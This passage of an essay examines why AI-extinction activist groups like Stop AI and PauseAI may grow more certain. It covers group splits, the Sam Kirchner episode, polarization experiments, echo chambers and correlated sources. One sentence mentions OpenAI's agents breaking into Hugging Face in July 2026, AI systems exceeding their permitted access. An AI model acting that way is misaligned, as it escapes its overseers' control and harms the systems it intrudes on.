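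So the puzzle Yudkowsky set out to explain may be rarer than he thought. But his mechanism doesn't depend on it, and Kelly himself relies on the departures described in *When Prophecy Fails*. The psychologists counted 33 people at meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, of whom eight were heavily committed, seven had some doubts and 18 were hardly members. Some people left before the last deadline, including a woman who went out for a drink and never returned. If everyone except the eight had left, the heavily committed share would have risen from 24% to 100% without anyone becoming surer.

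### The split that produced Stop AI

Stop AI began when a few people left PauseAI, whose methods they found too mild. They had met on PauseAI's server on Discord, an online chat service. One of them, Sam Kirchner, had moved from Seattle to San Francisco and was organising protests under the name No AGI, meaning no AI as capable as a human at most mental work. In February 2024 he held a lawful protest outside OpenAI with PauseAI's American branch.

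Accounts of the break differ slightly. PauseAI US says it wouldn't let the founders of Stop AI take illegal action, such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors, so they started their own group. Holly Elmore, the leader of PauseAI US, told Goldman that she "kicked them out."

The new group used blunt language. Morgan reported that one banner read "AI Will Kill Us All" and that protesters chanted "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". The group called for a ban on its website "to prevent human extinction in 1-3 years", according to a City Journal opinion piece hostile to Stop AI.

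A split like this concentrates the most convinced people in the new group. Suppose 100 active members of PauseAI were 60% convinced on average, and five of them, each 95% convinced, left to found a new group. PauseAI's average would fall to about 58%, a barely noticeable drop, while the new group's would start at 95%.

But the quarrel was over tactics, so the split brought together people who were convinced that lawbreaking was necessary. Their average credence in doom was higher than the original group's only if they were also surer of doom than the members who stayed. Elmore stayed, and her public statements about extinction suggest that she was very worried.

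### A new leader and an alleged assault

Over the next year and a half, people joined Stop AI as well as left it. Wynd Kaufmyn started going to meetings after she met both founders at a protest in support of Palestine, and she told Morgan that the underlying problem was "corporations running the world". A newcomer like her can change a group's outlook as much as a departure can. Co-founder Guido Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, according to Morgan, though Stop AI later said it had removed him.

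On 28 October 2025 the members elected Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, leader. He had joined only that year. He wanted a more hopeful message, because he thought people who get too scared "just kind of shut down".

Kirchner, who was 27, preferred the gloomier message. Friends said he thought smarter-than-human AI was imminent and almost certain to end human life, and that he often talked about how it might kill his sister. He had also publicly committed to nonviolence many times, and his friends had believed him.

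At a planning meeting on 16 November, Kirchner argued with the others about the wording for a demonstration and walked out. Hall alleges that Kirchner confronted him that evening, demanded access to the group's money and, when Hall refused, punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn didn't see this happen, but said she went to the hospital with Hall, who showed a reporter his discharge form. The next day, according to Hall, Kirchner was apologetic but frustrated by the movement's slow progress, and said that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Reporters have been unable to reach Kirchner for comment.

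Stop AI expelled him. He then missed a court hearing over his February arrest, and before dawn on 21 November he posted on X that he no longer belonged to the group. Members who went to his home in West Oakland that morning found it unlocked and him gone. He had taken his bicycle and camping gear but left his phone and laptop. The members warned the police and the AI companies that he might be a danger to himself or others.

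OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside that day and to take off their badges when they left the building, according to WIRED. Shortly before 11 a.m., police had received a call about a man allegedly threatening to hurt people near the company's offices. Police radio traffic included Kirchner's name and a claim that he might have bought weapons to use at other OpenAI sites. Goldman reported that callers told police he had threatened to "murder people" at several offices.

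Stop AI's account was milder. The group said it knew of no specific threat, and that when members were last in touch with Kirchner, on the Thursday evening, they didn't believe he had a weapon or the means to get one. It said only that the person he had allegedly assaulted feared he might get one. City Journal said he had wanted the group's money to buy a weapon, which Stop AI's statement doesn't claim.

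The police version may not be independent evidence of a threat. Stop AI members had called the police, and Morgan attributes the lockdown to one of those calls. A warning that Kirchner might get a weapon could have become a report that he had bought weapons as it passed from caller to police to company. It is also possible that someone else heard him make a real threat. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff that day there was no sign of "active threat activity".

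Kirchner was still missing in July 2026, when Omni's *Motståndet mot AI växer* summarised a Wall Street Journal article about him. According to Omni, he had told a friend at their last meeting that it was too late for nonviolence. None of these reports connects him to any attack since he disappeared. Two people who knew him suspected he had gone camping.

### What the expulsion changed

His friends' descriptions suggest that Kirchner was the group's most convinced member. If he was, expelling him lowered its average credence, just as losing the two members at 95% lowers the average from 63% to 55%. The group's public tone did soften. Its last public event of 2025 was a vigil at San Francisco City Hall, where members prayed for everyone's lives, including those of people who work at AI companies. Kaufmyn told Morgan that they wanted to be honest about the stakes without making the message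 "all doom".

However, the softer tone is poor evidence that the remaining members were less certain of doom. Hall wanted it for its effect on listeners, and he had wanted it before Kirchner left. A leader who thinks extinction is 95% likely could still choose a hopeful banner if he thought frightened people stay at home.

The expulsion also left Kirchner without the people who had restrained him. One ally used to talk to him about toning things down, and the members had refused him money. He and Reichstadter had already left PauseAI, where they had daily contact with people who thought even a peaceful blockade went too far. At Stop AI, he had still been among people who accepted blockades but rejected violence. The two departures left him with fewer people who would object, and may have made both groups more moderate.

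It's unclear how much this mattered. The alleged assault and the remark about nonviolence both came before his expulsion, so the group had already failed to restrain him. Yudkowsky's advice to tolerate dissenters is about opinions, and Stop AI could hardly have kept a member it believed had beaten its leader. Members stayed in contact with him for days afterwards, and City Journal credited the group with alerting the police.

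Stop AI's rule against violence seems to have deterred another man from getting involved. The 20-year-old accused of trying to firebomb Sam Altman's home had joined the group's public online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Members told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting, according to a Stop AI statement that Goldman quoted. The alleged attack came several months later. The rule kept violent talk off the forum, but it also kept members from trying to change any violent views he held.

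### Short deadlines

After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, asked people on X to "act with care" and to find him. Ellen also wrote, "Stop with the 'AGI may kill us all by 2027' shit please."

Ellen was objecting to a deadline, which can affect what people do even if it doesn't change how likely they think extinction is. Suppose two activists both think extinction is 90% likely, but one expects it within two years and the other within 20. The second would see time for elections, a treaty and a mass movement, while slow, peaceful methods may look useless to the first. According to City Journal, Kirchner once said on a podcast that he and other members didn't care about their criminal records because "we're all going to be dead soon".

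Critics of the protest groups blame the rhetoric more broadly. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious followers even without a call to violence. Mauro Lubrano of the University of Bath, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it wrong to blame such groups for violence merely because they exist, and warned that ignoring people's concerns can make them resentful.

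Many people, including many AI researchers and lawful protesters, share Kirchner's fear and would never hurt anyone. The reported violence involves very few people, so fear of extinction on its own is a very weak predictor of violence. Fear combined with a belief that little time is left may be a somewhat stronger predictor, but there are too few cases to tell, and Kirchner was also under great personal strain.

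A deadline also makes a belief easier to test. Stop AI's website gives one to three years, which, counting from late 2025, will have passed by the end of 2028. If nothing terrible has happened by then, members could move the date, as the Jehovah's Witnesses have done. Festinger's account suggests that the most committed would recruit harder than ever, while Kelly's suggests that many members would quietly drift away. The few who remained would then be unusually certain, even if none of them had become surer.

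## What discussion among like-minded people does to their beliefs

People who stay in a group keep talking to one another, and this may itself make them more certain of their beliefs. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1960s. In the usual experiment, they ask people for their opinions privately, have them discuss the subject in a small group, and then ask them privately again. The same people answer both times, so people joining or leaving can't explain a change in the average opinion. The second answers are private because people sometimes agree with a group aloud without changing their minds.

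### From risky advice to polarization

Experiments have found that discussion can make groups more willing to take risks or more cautious, depending on which way members leaned at the start. In 1961 James Stoner asked groups to advise an imaginary person choosing between a safe option and a risky one with a better payoff. Each member named the lowest chance of success at which the risk would be worth taking. After discussion, they accepted lower chances than before. Later experiments found that discussing some dilemmas made groups more cautious.

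Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same pattern in political attitudes in 1969. They had French students discuss President de Gaulle, whom the students tended to like, and the Americans, whom they tended to distrust. According to Sunstein (2009), the second discussion was about American intentions in giving foreign aid. Afterwards the students liked de Gaulle more and distrusted the Americans more. A change in mood alone can't explain this, because the two attitudes moved in opposite directions.

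By 1995, more than 200 studies had found that when everyone in a group already leans the same way, discussion pushes them further in that direction (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, 1995).

Stoner's subjects, unlike those in the French experiment, were naming a threshold, much like how likely a person would have to think an AI catastrophe is before joining a blockade. Talking about blockades in a group could therefore lower its members' thresholds and make them more willing to be arrested, even if nobody's estimate of the risk changed.

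### Two cities in Colorado

For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 ordinary citizens from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. The participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with others from their own city. The liberals became more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative.

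Opinions moved most clearly on an international treaty against global warming. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 is neutral, the Colorado Springs average fell from about 5 to about 3. The Boulder average was already above 9, so it could rise only slightly. The sample of 63 people was small, but a general drift of opinion during the day can't explain why the two cities moved apart.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) found in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even people's anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike after discussion, so people weren't merely performing for the group. A group can therefore lose its internal disagreement in a single discussion, even if no one leaves.

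The treaty result is slightly odd, because a group that averages 5 out of 10 has no lean for discussion to amplify. But the people in Colorado Springs leaned conservative in general, and they may have talked themselves into the view they thought conservatives should hold.

### Three explanations

Polarization may happen because members hear new arguments for the view they already lean towards. Each member mostly knows arguments for that view, but they don't all know the same ones.

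Suppose six people start with even odds that AI will be disastrous. Each argument for disaster doubles a person's odds, and each argument against halves them. Each person has heard three arguments for and one against, so their odds are 8 / 2 = 4, a credence of 80%. Together they know six arguments for and two against. If they share them all, everyone's odds become 64 / 4 = 16, or 94%. If they share only the arguments for disaster, the odds become 64 / 2 = 32, or 97%. If all six had known the same four arguments from the start, the discussion would not have changed their odds.

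A second explanation is social comparison. People like to be a little ahead of their group in whatever direction the group admires. At a meeting where everyone prides herself on facing the danger squarely, each woman might think her risk estimate of 70% is bolder than most. When she learns that 70% is the average, she moves to 75% to stay ahead, and the others do the same.

The remaining explanation, group identity, is that people who think of themselves as members of a group adopt the view that best sets it apart from outsiders. The direction of the shift would then depend on which outsiders they compare themselves with. Stop AI's members would see their typical member as certain of doom if they compared themselves with the staff of AI companies, but as patient and peaceful if they compared themselves with the man accused of trying to firebomb Sam Altman's home.

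The explanations predict different results in some situations:

| Situation | New arguments | Social comparison | Group identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People hear arguments but don't learn what others think | Views shift | No shift | Views shift if the arguments come from their own group |
| People learn what others think but hear no arguments | No shift | Views shift | Views shift towards what is typical of the group |
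| Two opposed camps talk in one room | The camps move closer | The camps move apart | The camps move apart if they see each other as rivals |

### Tests that separate the explanations

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur gave people new arguments without telling them where anyone else stood, and their views still polarized. Other researchers showed people the spread of a group's opinions without any discussion, and their views polarized too. Brauer and colleagues describe both sets of results and conclude that each explanation has abundant support.

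Supporters of the arguments explanation were slower to accept this. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, a reply to critics from the late 1970s, maintained that arguments alone were an adequate explanation. Supporters can say that a person who sees a surprisingly strong opinion will try to think of reasons for it, and so come up with new arguments herself. This makes the explanation hard to refute with experiments that show people only opinions.

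In 1986 Daniel Isenberg combined 33 results from 21 articles and found that arguments and social comparison both contribute to the shift in opinion, and that the effects of arguments tend to be larger. The average correlation with the shift was about 0.75 in tests of arguments and about 0.44 in tests of comparison, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. These figures don't show that arguments matter more in every group, because an experimenter testing arguments will supply plenty of them, whereas a group that has met for years may have no new ones to share.

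Discussion between two opposed camps gives a cleaner test of the two explanations. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two such experiments with 455 undergraduates. The camps moved much closer together, which the arguments explanation predicts and social comparison doesn't. Each group as a whole also moved further in the direction it already leaned, but by much less than the camps converged. The camps converged less on popular topics, probably because people had already heard the other side's arguments.

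Research on identity has found that an argument's persuasiveness depends partly on who makes it. In 1984 Diane Mackie and Joel Cooper played students a recorded discussion about standardised tests. The students' views shifted more when they believed the speakers belonged to a group they were about to join than when they believed the speakers were its rivals. Michael Hogg, John Turner and Barbara Davidson reported in 1990 that groups facing a more reckless rival became more cautious, while those facing a more cautious rival took more risks. New arguments alone can't easily explain why the same words are more persuasive from some speakers than from others, although people may just listen more closely to those they expect to work with.

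*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) raises a different difficulty for the arguments explanation. The researchers had a language model rate 6,232 statements from real discussions in 116 small groups at American colleges and universities. The more strongly a group's statements supported a proposal, the further its members' opinions moved towards it, even among members who had said nothing on the subject. The link was stronger when speakers backed up their points with examples or anecdotes, but no stronger when they brought up something new.

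If new arguments drive the shift, novelty should have mattered. But the model classified statements by whether they were new to the conversation, and a repeated point may still be new to someone who missed it earlier. The study was also observational, so people may have made supportive statements because their minds were already changing.

### Repetition and agreement

Group discussion can polarize people through stating their own views as well as through hearing others'. To separate the two effects, Brauer and colleagues put 140 students in groups of four whose members agreed on five political issues. The students met in pairs for one minute at a time, and each had 30 seconds to state a view on an assigned issue. Over 15 meetings, a student might state her view on one issue six times and never mention another. How often she heard about an issue varied separately.

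The more often students stated a view, the more extreme it became. The effect was larger in groups where members used one another's arguments. In a second experiment, the researchers told some groups to use each other's arguments and others to avoid doing so. Repetition again had a larger effect in the groups told to use them.

A protester repeats her case much more than these students did. Stop AI's members explain the danger to passers-by, police officers, reporters and newcomers, often in phrases picked up from one another. On this evidence, a member could become more certain of her views just by repeating them while handing out leaflets, even if nobody agreed with her or told her anything new.

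Learning that others agree with them also makes people more confident, even when they hear no reasons. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) had 2,159 people read moral disputes from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. Participants said who was at fault and how confident they were. Some then saw how many forum users agreed with them, how certain each side sounded, or both, and everyone answered again.

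When people saw this information, their confidence rose in 21 to 26% of the judgments they didn't already hold with full confidence, compared with 8.6% when they saw none. People who saw it were also more likely to lose confidence or change their verdict. People who saw only how certain each side sounded were more likely to gain confidence when those who agreed with them sounded certain. When they could also see how many users were on each side, the other side's certainty no longer made a clear difference.

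In a protest group, nearly everyone who speaks is on the member's own side and sounds certain, partly because people who disagreed never joined.

### One-sided and two-sided groups in 2026

Two experiments from 2026 suggest that the make-up of a group matters more than discussion itself. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), from Google DeepMind and MIT, put 1,173 Americans into groups of three for a ten-minute text chat about a policy. They mainly wanted to know whether reflecting with a chatbot beforehand would improve the conversation. They tried to give every group at least one supporter and one opponent, but on two of the three policies too many people were on the same side, so 88 groups had no opposing views.

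Extremity ran from 0, a neutral answer, to 3, the strongest possible agreement or disagreement. The one-sided groups rose from 2.08 to 2.39 during the ten-minute chat, about a third of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The two-sided groups started further from the end but rose only from 1.92 to 1.96, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers did not randomly assign people to one-sided groups, and they made this comparison only after the experiment. Most of the one-sided groups discussed whether to end federal funding for public broadcasters, and people's views on that subject may harden faster whoever they talk to. After adjusting for topic, starting opinion and demographics, a gap of 0.23 points remained between the two kinds of group, so the topic probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

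Some participants spent seven minutes writing alone about their view before the group chat. When the chat began, their opinions were slightly more extreme than those of people who had watched an irrelevant video, which fits the work on repetition. People who talked with the chatbot, which asked them how an opponent might reason, showed no clear increase in extremity. In one-sided groups, their opinions also changed least during the chat, but the differences there were too small to rule out chance.

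Goyal and colleagues studied what happens when organisers work to keep a discussion balanced. They analysed two large online events. One was about the metaverse and had participants from 32 countries, and the other was about how generative AI should deal with its users. People read briefings with arguments on both sides, talked in small groups and questioned experts. A randomly chosen control group only answered surveys.

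People whose opinions were far from the average moved back towards it slightly more if they had taken part. The researchers measured this on a scale where 0 means that people's starting opinions had no bearing on how they moved. Participants scored 0.591 at the first event and 0.564 at the second, compared with 0.582 and 0.526 for the control groups. The control groups also scored high because people who answer a survey a little carelessly tend to give less extreme answers the second time. The discussions therefore had a real but slight moderating effect. Overall disagreement fell less among participants than in the control group at the first event, but more at the second.

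These results may explain why reviewers find the literature divided. Goyal and colleagues cite a review of 80 papers, about half of which reported more polarization after discussion and half less. Even a like-minded group may not necessarily polarize. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) mention recent work in which such groups became less extreme when their discussion was well structured. At a student assembly on sustainability, they also tried an AI tool that voices the objections of absent people, such as small business owners. The students said it raised points they had overlooked, though the trial wasn't designed to show whether it changed their views on policy.

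Whether a group is two-sided depends on the question. Stop AI's members argued bitterly over messages and money in November 2025, but none of them is known to have argued that AI is safe. If a group's members disagree about blockades but agree about extinction, the experiments suggest that discussion would make them surer about extinction, while on blockades they would stay divided or even move closer together.

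### Reading like-minded posts

Being surrounded by agreement online doesn't always polarize people the way discussion in the laboratory does. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Brendan Nyhan and colleagues ran an experiment on 23,377 American users around the 2020 election. For three months they cut what some users saw from like-minded friends, pages and groups by about a third. This had no measurable effect on how extreme the users' politics were, how much they disliked the other party or whether they believed false claims.

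The experiment tested whether removing some like-minded posts makes people less extreme, not whether adding them makes people more extreme. Someone who has held the same politics for 20 years may not change her views whatever Facebook shows her, and participants could still see the other two thirds of the like-minded posts. But the experiment lasted three months, much longer than a ten-minute chat, and its result counts against the idea that mere exposure to agreement steadily makes people more extreme. Facebook users mostly scroll past posts without having to answer them, while activists state their views aloud to people they know. If that difference explains the results, a group's weekly meetings affect its members' beliefs more than their reading does.

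### Attitudes and credences

Most of these experiments measured attitudes rather than credences, which are judgments of how probable a claim is. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of how researchers model changes of opinion, contrasts opinions with factual statements that are true or false whoever makes them. By this distinction, the claim that AI will cause human extinction is a prediction, however much feelings influence people's answers, and not an opinion like the view that the government should pay for public television.

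A person who moves from "agree" to "strongly agree" that AI is dangerous after a rousing meeting may have come to think the danger is more likely. She may also still put the risk at 60% but care about it more, or have decided that even a 10% risk is outrageous. An attitude scale would record the same change in each case.

Psychologists have sometimes used measures closer to credences. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* covers eleven experiments, most of them in West Germany, on accepting risks, estimating probabilities and negotiating. Estimates of ordinary probabilities may still be a poor guide to beliefs about extinction, because people don't usually build identities or friendships around them.

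A shift that looks small in percentage points can also be large in odds. Suppose that a discussion moved credences a third of the way to certainty, as the chats moved attitudes a third of the way to the end of the scale. There is no evidence that credences do move this much, but the example shows the effect. Someone at 60% would reach about 73%, and someone at 95% would reach about 97%. The first person moves 13 points and the second less than two, but their odds rise by factors of about 1.8 and 1.5. If members arrive nearly certain, a survey in percentages could therefore miss a shift that matters as much as the one from 60% to 73%.

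### One chat and years of meetings

Laboratory groups are usually strangers who meet once, while activists may meet every week for years. The effect of one laboratory discussion can't simply be multiplied by the number of meetings, because that gives absurd results. If each meeting moved members a third of the remaining way to certainty, someone who joined at 80% would pass 99% by the eighth meeting, and within a year nobody in any campaign group would have any real doubt.

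If the explanations for polarization are right, most of the shift should come early. A newcomer hears most of the group's arguments and learns where everyone stands in her first few meetings, so later meetings have less to change her mind with. In the survey of Nate Soares's audience at Harvard, the people who knew least about AI risk shifted most, which fits this pattern. Guido Reichstadter had thought about the danger for about two decades before he co-founded Stop AI, so he had probably already heard most of the arguments.

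Repetition and identity could strengthen a member's beliefs over a longer period. She keeps stating her view, and each arrest gives her another reason to see herself as someone who is sure. Regular meetings may also preserve a shift that would otherwise fade. Most experiments measure opinions again within minutes of the discussion, so they can't show whether a person would return to her old view after a month at home.

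Activists also hear things that laboratory groups don't. Between meetings they read the news, talk to their families and get heckled on the pavement. Some of this could moderate their views, although a hostile crowd may instead make them more aware of belonging to the group. News can also change the whole group's views at once. Members who became more certain after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 may have been reacting to the event, and comparing their views in June and August couldn't separate its effect from that of their meetings.

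Discussion probably shifts beliefs in AI-risk groups in the same direction as in the laboratory, because these groups are one-sided on the main question, their members repeat the case often, and they have clear outsiders to define themselves against. The shift should be largest in people who joined with moderate confidence in the argument and had heard only part of it, like the undecided newcomers in Ziad Munson's study of anti-abortion activists. Discussion can explain very little about the beliefs of a founder who was nearly certain before the group existed. The experiments can't be used to estimate the size of the shift in these groups, because they used a different scale and different people, and their discussions lasted a tiny fraction of the time.

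### A study of credences in a real group

No well-known study has tracked how confident members of an AI-risk group are in their beliefs over time. An anonymous survey of newcomers, repeated a year later, could measure any change, but it couldn't separate the effect of meetings from that of the year's news. To separate them, researchers would also need to survey similar people who were keen to join but hadn't yet met the group.

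PauseAI could test whether meetings make its volunteers surer of their views. When 681 people volunteered in one week of September 2026, it could have drawn lots to decide who would start weekly meetings immediately and who would wait three months. Both groups would have seen the same headlines, so if those who attended had become surer than those who waited, the meetings would have been the likely cause.

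Each volunteer would privately estimate the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment by a fixed date, before the first meeting and then every month. Researchers should also ask for the lowest probability at which the volunteer would risk arrest, because Stoner's result suggests that this threshold may change independently of the estimate. People on the waiting list would have to answer as often, since stating a view repeatedly can make it more extreme. Volunteers who stopped attending would also have to keep answering.

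The study would need about 140 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of five points, if individual credences typically change by 15 points up or down over three months for all sorts of reasons. Members of the same discussion group influence one another, which could double the number needed. Stop AI, with about 20 people at its events, is far too small for such a study.

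Organisers could also invite a well-informed sceptic to half of the discussion groups, again chosen by lot. Li and colleagues' results suggest that members of those groups would shift much less. If members of both kinds of group shifted equally, like-mindedness would not be the cause, and the researchers would have to look for one that both kinds of meeting share, such as the arguments.

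## How closed communities filter arguments and repeat the same sources

Even outside meetings, an activist may hear only one side. If her friends and the writers and podcasters she follows all expect AI to kill everyone, she may never hear a good objection. She may also count one opinion many times, because she hears it from many people who all got it from the same source.

### Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

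In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of closed community. In an *epistemic bubble*, members don't hear relevant outside voices, often by accident. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from friends who are professors of aesthetics. They are intelligent and reliable, and keep him well informed about opera and avant-garde art, but he could miss that his country was sliding into fascism.

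In an *echo chamber*, members may hear outsiders but have learned to distrust them. They trust one another far more than they trust anyone else, and to belong, a person has to accept beliefs that justify this, for example that outsiders are dishonest.

Supplying a missing fact or argument can burst a bubble, but it may make an echo chamber stronger. Suppose an organiser warns newcomers that AI company employees will call the danger science fiction because they own shares. When an employee does say this, the organiser's prediction has come true, so the newcomers ignore the employee and trust the organiser more. Nguyen takes this mechanism from the philosopher Endre Begby, who calls it evidential pre-emption.

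The organiser may be right about the employees, who have money at stake. Nguyen accepts that widespread distrust is sometimes appropriate, as it was for opponents of the Nazis in Germany during the party's rise. In an echo chamber, members distrust all outsiders, however reliable, because they are outsiders. An AI-risk group could be sensible to doubt company spokespeople, but it would look much more like an echo chamber if its members were just as quick to dismiss a retired professor with no shares.

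### How to tell which one describes an AI-risk group

A survey of what activists read could reveal a bubble but not an echo chamber, because a person can read the other side's articles every day and believe none of them. Nguyen makes this objection to studies that claim to refute the existence of both by showing that liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites.

Researchers could ask members to write the best case they can against AI doom, and have sceptics judge whether it is fair. People in a bubble would do badly, but people in an echo chamber might do well because they have often heard the objections along with reasons to dismiss them.

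The researchers could then show members a new objection and attribute it at random to a fellow activist, an AI company employee or an academic with no stake in the matter. If the group were only a bubble, the objection should change members' estimates of the risk by about the same amount whatever the source. In an echo chamber, it would change them much more when attributed to the activist, and might even make members more confident of doom when attributed to the employee. Most people listen more closely to their own side, so the researchers should run the same test on AI company staff for comparison.

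No well-known study has tested Stop AI or PauseAI in this way. Wynd Kaufmyn's choice of trial witnesses is only weak evidence of openness to outsiders, because Stuart Russell already agreed that AI was dangerous and she hoped Sam Altman would have to talk about the dangers too. Stronger evidence would be an activist changing her mind about something important because of a critic.

### Why twenty friends can count as little more than one

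Nguyen borrows an example from Wittgenstein about a man who looks through a stack of identical newspapers and becomes more confident in a headline with each copy. Only the first copy adds evidence. An activist's friends are not exact copies of one another, so their agreement does add some evidence, and there is a formula for how much.

Suppose *N* equally reliable people estimate the same thing, and *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. *r* is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they all make the same error. The average of their estimates is as accurate as the average from *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*) equally reliable people whose errors are unrelated. For twenty friends whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, that is 20 / 16.2, or about 1.2 people.

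The number is so low because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose each friend's estimate contains an error from a book they have all read, with an average squared size of 4, and an error of her own, with an average squared size of 1. The shared error is four fifths of the total, so *r* is 0.8. When the estimates of 20 friends are averaged, their individual errors mostly cancel, falling from 1 to 1/20, but the shared error stays at 4. The total falls only from 5 to 4.05, and 5 / 4.05 is about 1.2.

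| Correlation between errors | 5 friends count as | 20 friends count as | 100 friends count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

However many friends she has, they can never count as more than 1/*r* people, which is 1.25 when the correlation is 0.8.

This makes a large difference to her credence. Suppose one well-informed friend's belief in doom is enough evidence to double her odds. If she treated 20 such friends as independent, she would double her odds 20 times, multiplying them by about a million. If she counted them as 1.2 people, and their estimates followed a bell curve, she would multiply her odds by only about 2.4.

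An outsider's estimate would help her far more than another friend's. A twenty-first friend would add less than a thousandth of a person to the count, while an equally reliable outsider whose errors were unrelated to the group's would add one. To combine all these estimates as accurately as possible, she should give the outsider about 45% of the weight and split the other 55% among the 20 friends. Each friend gets so little weight because they have all read the same book, and their estimates mostly repeat what it says.

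What matters is the correlation between people's errors, which she can't calculate from how much they agree. Twenty doctors who examine an X-ray and say a leg is broken may agree because it is broken. The figure of 0.8 is an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for an AI-risk group or can measure it directly for a question about extinction. Researchers could ask members to predict things that happen sooner, such as when an AI system will pass a particular test, and see how often their predictions are wrong in the same direction.

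### Shared books, forums and speakers

People worried about AI often draw on the same few sources. Ozy Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) describes how a series of essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky drew together the rationalist community, a network of people who want to think more clearly and were among the first to warn about AI. If one activist has read those essays, another has read Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, and a third has heard Soares speak, their conclusions aren't independent.

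A single speaker can also quickly lead many people into the same error. If Soares's argument has a flaw, many of the people who raised their estimates after his Harvard talk now share the same mistake.

People who rely on the same source can still provide additional evidence if they chose that source well. Nguyen discusses scientists who accept climate change because they trust specialists, without having analysed the data themselves. Their agreement still counts as evidence because they have good reasons for trusting those specialists. Similarly, a friend who has checked Yudkowsky's argument against his critics' replies provides more evidence than one who just repeats it.

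### Who looks for the arguments

Even someone who read everything written about AI risk could get a one-sided picture. The forecaster Nuño Sempere has argued that people seek out arguments for the risk more than arguments against it. This would be unsurprising, because someone who thinks AI will kill everyone has more reason to spend years working out how it could happen than someone who finds the idea silly has to spend years refuting it.

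Suppose there are ten good arguments for doom and ten against, and each one for doom doubles the odds a person gives it, while each one against halves them. Someone who started at even odds and knew all 20 would still be at even odds. But if writers have so far found eight of the arguments for doom and only two of those against, a person who has read all ten will have odds of 256 / 4 = 64 to 1, a credence of 98%. Reading more critics wouldn't help her, because nobody has thought of the other eight counterarguments yet.

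She can correct for this only by asking how hard people have tried to show that AI is safe. The lack of good arguments for safety is evidence of danger if hundreds of able people have spent years looking for them, but almost no evidence if hardly anyone has tried.

The search for arguments is less lopsided than the number of essays suggests, because AI companies would profit from a convincing argument that their products can't cause a catastrophe, and they employ many people who could recognise one. A one-sentence objection, such as the claim that nobody has shown how today's systems could acquire dangerous goals, also isn't weaker than a book just because it is shorter.

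### What AI experts have heard

Many AI experts seem to know little about the arguments for risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in machine learning. Field had emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

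He asked how well they knew various terms. One was *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in existence, whatever their ultimate aims. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard the term or had only heard of it, and 58% said the same of *scalable oversight*, ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than people.

People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from not knowing the research rather than from rejecting it. If so, many experts are also cut off from relevant research, and activists shouldn't treat their lack of worry as a considered judgment.

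But worry could instead lead people to learn the terms, since someone who fears AI has a reason to read about it. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and learning such terms is part of their job. Some of the correlations were also weak. Knowing about instrumental convergence correlated at only −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounted for about 5% of the variation in that view. In the Harvard survey, there was no noticeable link between reading and worry before the talk.

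People can also know an argument without knowing its vocabulary. Although most respondents didn't know the term instrumental convergence, 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is much of what the term means. Someone can think carefully about whether a machine would resist being switched off without ever visiting the forums where people use this phrase.

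Field found a smaller gap in the other direction, with the most worried respondents knowing slightly less about standard machine-learning methods than the others. He also had each respondent read one of four passages, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. The warnings made no clear difference to people's views, but only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 for each passage, so the survey could have detected only large shifts.

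### Forecasters who argued for eight weeks

If two groups disagree only because they haven't heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring their estimates closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were experts on the threats, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The two groups disagreed widely about AI, and the institute ran a second project in April and May 2023 to find out why.

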